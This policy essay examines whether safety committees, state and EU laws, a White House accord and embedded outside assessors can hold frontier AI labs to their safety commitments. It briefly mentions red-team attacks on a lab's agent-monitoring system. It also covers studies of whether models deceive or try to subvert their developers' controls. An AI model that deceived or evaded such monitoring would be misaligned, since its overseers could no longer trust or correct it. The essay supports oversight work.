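The four-vote rule makes wrongly excused gaps rarer, but it also holds up harmless cases. Suppose that each member has a 30% chance of wrongly excusing a gap that matters. If they judge independently, at least three of the five will do so about 16% of the time, but at least four only 3% of the time. Now suppose that the gap is harmless and each member has a 70% chance of seeing this. Four or more will agree only 53% of the time, so the panel will hold up almost half of the harmless cases. Members who have all read the same briefing won't judge independently, so the protection is weaker than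 calculated here.

Even with a charter, the company can release a model over the ethics board's objection. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence of ignoring an ethics board is liability under the contract. The charter therefore needs a penalty large enough to deter the company. The company may also ask for the power to override the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let the directors do this if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did. A candidate who accepts such a term could insist that the company publish who overrode the ethics board and why.

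### Costly false alarms

A panel with a veto may well refuse more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose two models in 100 are seriously dangerous, and the panel refuses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. For every 100 models, it refuses an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. If each mistake costs $50 million, the total is $245 million, and the veto is worth having only if each dangerous release it prevents would have done more than about $153 million of damage.

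A model that could help make a biological weapon easily passes that test, but one whose worst fault is giving rude answers doesn't. This is a good argument for limiting the veto to severe harms and leaving the panel to advise on everything else. Short stops also limit the harm from mistakes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would let any staff member trigger an initial halt over an imminent and extreme risk, but require increasingly senior approval to extend it.

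### Compliant members, or no body at all

Companies may respond to demanding terms by appointing more compliant members, and good appointment rules only partly prevent this. At FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, public representatives must outnumber industry ones. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes continuing worries about "composition drift" as those representatives' own conflicts of interest change. Under the invented charter, three compliant members could approve any complete file. The other two could block the shortcuts and publish their dissent, but couldn't stop the release.

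A company might also decide not to create a committee or board at all. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board that can bind them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 AI companies provided for a board-level risk committee. A candidate who insists on all eight terms could therefore lose the chance to do some good with four.

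A member who can't secure every term can still decide which ones to give up. If the company refuses a veto, early access and the right to publish dissent become more important, because most of her leverage then comes from evidence and publicity. She gains little from a veto without early access. If the company refuses both early access and the right to publish, it probably wants her name more than her judgement, and she should decline the role.

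### Sharing the blame

A panel that approves a model shares responsibility for it. If trouble appears six months later, members can't criticise the company without admitting their own mistake, so they may keep quiet. Making them personally answerable for every bad outcome wouldn't help, because they might then refuse anything difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge whether a decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

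Members can make later criticism easier by writing down their doubts when they vote yes, along with what would change their minds. The charter could also require that serious incidents go to people who hadn't approved the model. At the Oversight Board, a majority of all the members can already send a draft decision to a new panel.

Another approach is to give one outsider full access and the right to publish but no vote. She would have no approvals of her own to defend, but she also couldn't withhold approval.

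## Can law and outside assessors make voluntary oversight binding?

Unlike a charter, which a company must agree to, a law applies without the company's consent, and several laws now cover the largest labs. But these laws mostly punish a company for breaking its own published promises, so they help a safety committee only if the company has promised to listen to the committee.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

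California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers subjects including internal use of models, outside testing, and the governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. Only the state attorney general can bring a case against a company for breaking its framework, seeking up to $1 million per violation. A committee member whom managers had bypassed would therefore have to persuade the attorney general to act.

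In principle, SB 53 could give a committee a real veto. If a company wrote in its framework that no model goes on sale without the committee's approval, releasing one without that approval would break state law. But SB 53 itself doesn't require a company to have a safety committee or to obey one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An auditor who compared release dates with a committee's minutes could find a skipped review that the state would otherwise never hear about. However, the word "retain" suggests that the company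 chooses and pays its auditor, much as borrowers pay the agencies that rate them. And if a company's promise was vague, the auditor may have to conclude that the company kept it.

The American fines are also tiny compared with the value of a release. In the worked example of the fourth release, a delay cost the lab $80 million and the chance of enforcement was 60%. A penalty would have to exceed about $133 million to deter the lab, so California would need to prove at least 134 separate violations.

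The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. A company with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion, so even a chance of about 7% of that fine would deter it from avoiding the $80 million delay.

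Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. The safety chapter comes closer than the American laws to protecting a committee. Under it, companies should assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and provide the people, money, information and computing power the work needs. The suggested arrangement also includes an executive who monitors risk but doesn't run research or product development. The code doesn't give the overseers a veto or stop the company from replacing them.

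| Instrument | Who can act on a breach | What a breach can cost | What it does for a safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Backs whatever role the company's framework gives it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Much the same |
| EU AI Act and its code | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; loss of the European market | The code calls for independent oversight with resources |
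| White House Accord | Nobody, in court | Embarrassment, and perhaps the government's displeasure | Signatories promise a board committee |

No fine under either the California or the European law appears to be public, and California based its November suit against OpenAI on older laws.

### Why a company might promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers have a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose a lab expects that it will want to release two models a year without its committee's approval. It could write that the committee "must approve" every release, or that managers "may consult" it. If the fine were $1 million per violation, the stricter wording would cost at most $2 million a year, which a large lab might accept for the sake of its reputation. If the fine were $1.2 billion, the stricter wording could cost $2.4 billion a year, and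 the lab would almost certainly choose the weaker one. Higher fines therefore make a company more likely to keep its existing promises, but may also lead it to make fewer.

OpenAI has two frameworks, and Not For Private Gain complains that SB 53's penalties apply to the newer, narrower one. OpenAI says it designed that framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". This is consistent with OpenAI writing the enforceable document cautiously, but it doesn't show that the law caused OpenAI to weaken anything, because OpenAI also kept the older framework. The newer document is also only the public summary of what OpenAI has prepared for the EU, so the full version may give OpenAI's safety groups a larger role.

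SB 53 limits this incentive a little. A company must publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, and it can't make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. These rules make a retreat visible but don't prevent it. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by setting minimum terms itself, such as a right for the committee to see test results before a release. Then a company couldn't reduce its legal risk by promising less.

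The EU has done some of this for outside testing. Charnock and colleagues note that the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company searched early and found nobody suitable, but a signatory can't opt out simply because it prefers not to invite outsiders.

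### Protection for the person who reports a breach

An attorney general can't enforce a framework without knowing what happened inside the company, and often only an employee can tell them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

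This would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. If Korbak could show that the law covers the kind of work he did, that his warnings about monitoring concerned a serious enough danger, and that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its case rather than just cite confidentiality. But the law wouldn't protect an employee who took the same warning to a journalist or an outside nonprofit. Nothing public suggests that any of the three has brought a claim under the law.

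Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, give whoever filed a report an update at least monthly, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. A board committee can then hear bad news without relying on an executive's briefing. But a quarter can be too long to wait. The Hugging Face attack came two weeks after OpenAI decided to keep testing.

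SB 53 protects only employees, so it leaves out outside advisers, nonexecutive directors and trustees. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. New York's general whistleblower law protects independent contractors, who might include a paid panel member. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including nonexecutive board members and volunteers, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It isn't clear how much the directive would help a director of an American company who lives in California.

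U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and independent contractors nationwide, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

These laws could help a committee member who already has evidence of danger, but they do little for one whom the company ignores, stops inviting to meetings or doesn't reappoint. She might be able to argue that this was retaliation, but only if she had made a protected report, and most disagreements over whether a model is ready for release don't involve such a report.

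### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord may have changed little about OpenAI's structure, because OpenAI already had a board committee. xAI had no publicly known committee with power over releases, so it would have more to do. Such an accord can still give a committee some leverage, because a company that dissolved its committee would be breaking a public promise to a government that buys its products and can create problems for it. That leverage depends on how much the government cares whether the promise is kept. The same administration would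 prefer that companies not slow down much, so it might not object if a company overruled its committee to release a model sooner.

The accord may already have had one effect. In November, OpenAI said its new agreements with outside assessors supported its commitments under the accord, including one to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro. thezvi finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention a stronger promise Altman had made two weeks before the accord.

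### What the first assessors found

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab under agreed terms. Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested a model remotely, often shortly before release, so they learned little about how the company itself used the model.

METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. This is good evidence that even a small outside team can find something useful.

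The second assessment was harder. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice.

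In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues take this to mean access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. They recommend that assessors get whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse, and that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

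### OpenAI's terms

The agreements that OpenAI announced in November differ from one assessor to another.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with limits on evidence and on what employees said |
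| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Internal models and training runs | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected versions of the model, test transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one used only internally | A report on released models only |

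Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but not because it would make the company look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

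METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not decided what it would cover.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI provides computing power and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information.

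If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. The committee will also get the unredacted report. This could help both Transluce and the SSC, since Transluce has analysts, which the SSC seems to lack, and of the two, only the SSC can require a halt. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception, the committee will hear about it from someone who doesn't work for the company.

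The public would learn much less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and a similar finding about its successor would go only to the committee.

Transluce's published terms don't include a cooling-off period before its staff can take jobs at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect a company's intellectual property. That kind of rule might keep an assessor from taking OpenAI's secrets to a rival, but it wouldn't stop her from going easy on OpenAI in the hope of a job there, which is the more serious worry about independence.

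### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, which largely settles the factual question. The remaining dispute is over how much the difference matters and whether OpenAI has broken its promise or only begun to keep it.

Critics object most to the limits on contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. An employee with embarrassing information is unlikely to share it on those terms, especially after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seemed able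 to talk to employees at all. She mocked the idea of an "employee" who could talk only to "whitelisted coworkers" and had no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal conversation happens.

Another objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify this. An assessor could finish a very good study of deception in one model without learning that managers had skipped a committee's review of another.

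The three dismissed researchers made similar criticisms. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said that he asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and Mother Jones, which made much the same case, belongs to an organisation that has sued OpenAI. But their main complaints match what the assessors published.

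OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

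This is a reasonable defence of starting small, since a company that has recently suffered security failures has good reason to be careful about who reads its source code and messages. It's a weaker defence of the approved list, because the assessors' agreements already protect most of the secrets that an engineer outside the list might reveal. The agreement to "follow up in early 2027" with Transluce, using broader access, will be a better test of whether November's terms were a first step.

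Anthropic's promise was firmer, since Amodei committed to a continuing arrangement, but how far that arrangement has progressed is unclear. METR's March pilot lasted three weeks and covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring. A standing team could say little about whether Anthropic listens to its own safety bodies unless it could follow a problem from one model to the next and see decisions as well as software.

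### Do assessors lose leverage too?

Assessors depend on the lab to invite them back, so the lab has some of the same influence over them that it has over its own staff.

The timing of its pilot with OpenAI could put Transluce under pressure. The six-week pilot runs from early December to mid-January. The two organisations intend to begin a larger assessment early in 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next assessment. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because Transluce depends on OpenAI mainly for access.

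Having several assessors makes each one easier to replace. If METR insisted on its full proposal and walked away, OpenAI could still point to three others. Goodfire is in a particularly odd position because its client is also a possible future owner. According to thezvi, who compares Goodfire's role to contract work, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but criticising OpenAI would still be awkward.

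Apollo has already accepted less access than it said was needed. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot without that access. Thomson's officials reasoned in a similar way when they conceded a point to remain part of the discussions. But Apollo got the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine in return, and it would have learned very little by declining the pilot.

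There is also evidence that assessors have gained leverage. In survey answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI described arrangements under which outside testers' prerelease results were subject to nondisclosure agreements or its prior approval, and it had the final say over its own reports on its models. By November 2026, Transluce had editorial control, and Apollo could say when OpenAI had refused to confirm a finding. After METR published an uncomfortable account of the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI still signed a new agreement with it. However, much of this progress came after a scandal, when OpenAI badly needed credible outsiders, and that need may fade before the agreements come up for renewal.

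If all the respected assessors refused to work below the same minimum terms, a lab couldn't get around one by hiring another. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups, has published minimum conditions, and Transluce will use them to document how OpenAI treated it. To refuse worse terms, assessors would have to be willing to lose access together, which is hard for small organisations whose research depends on it.

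A legal right of access would help more. Charnock and colleagues point out that government inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. Those inspectors don't need to stay on good terms with the company to be let in again. The European Commission can similarly demand access to an AI model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor at OpenAI can take a dispute no further than the SSC. Charnock and colleagues would have serious concerns eventually go to a government body if the company and its board failed to deal with them.
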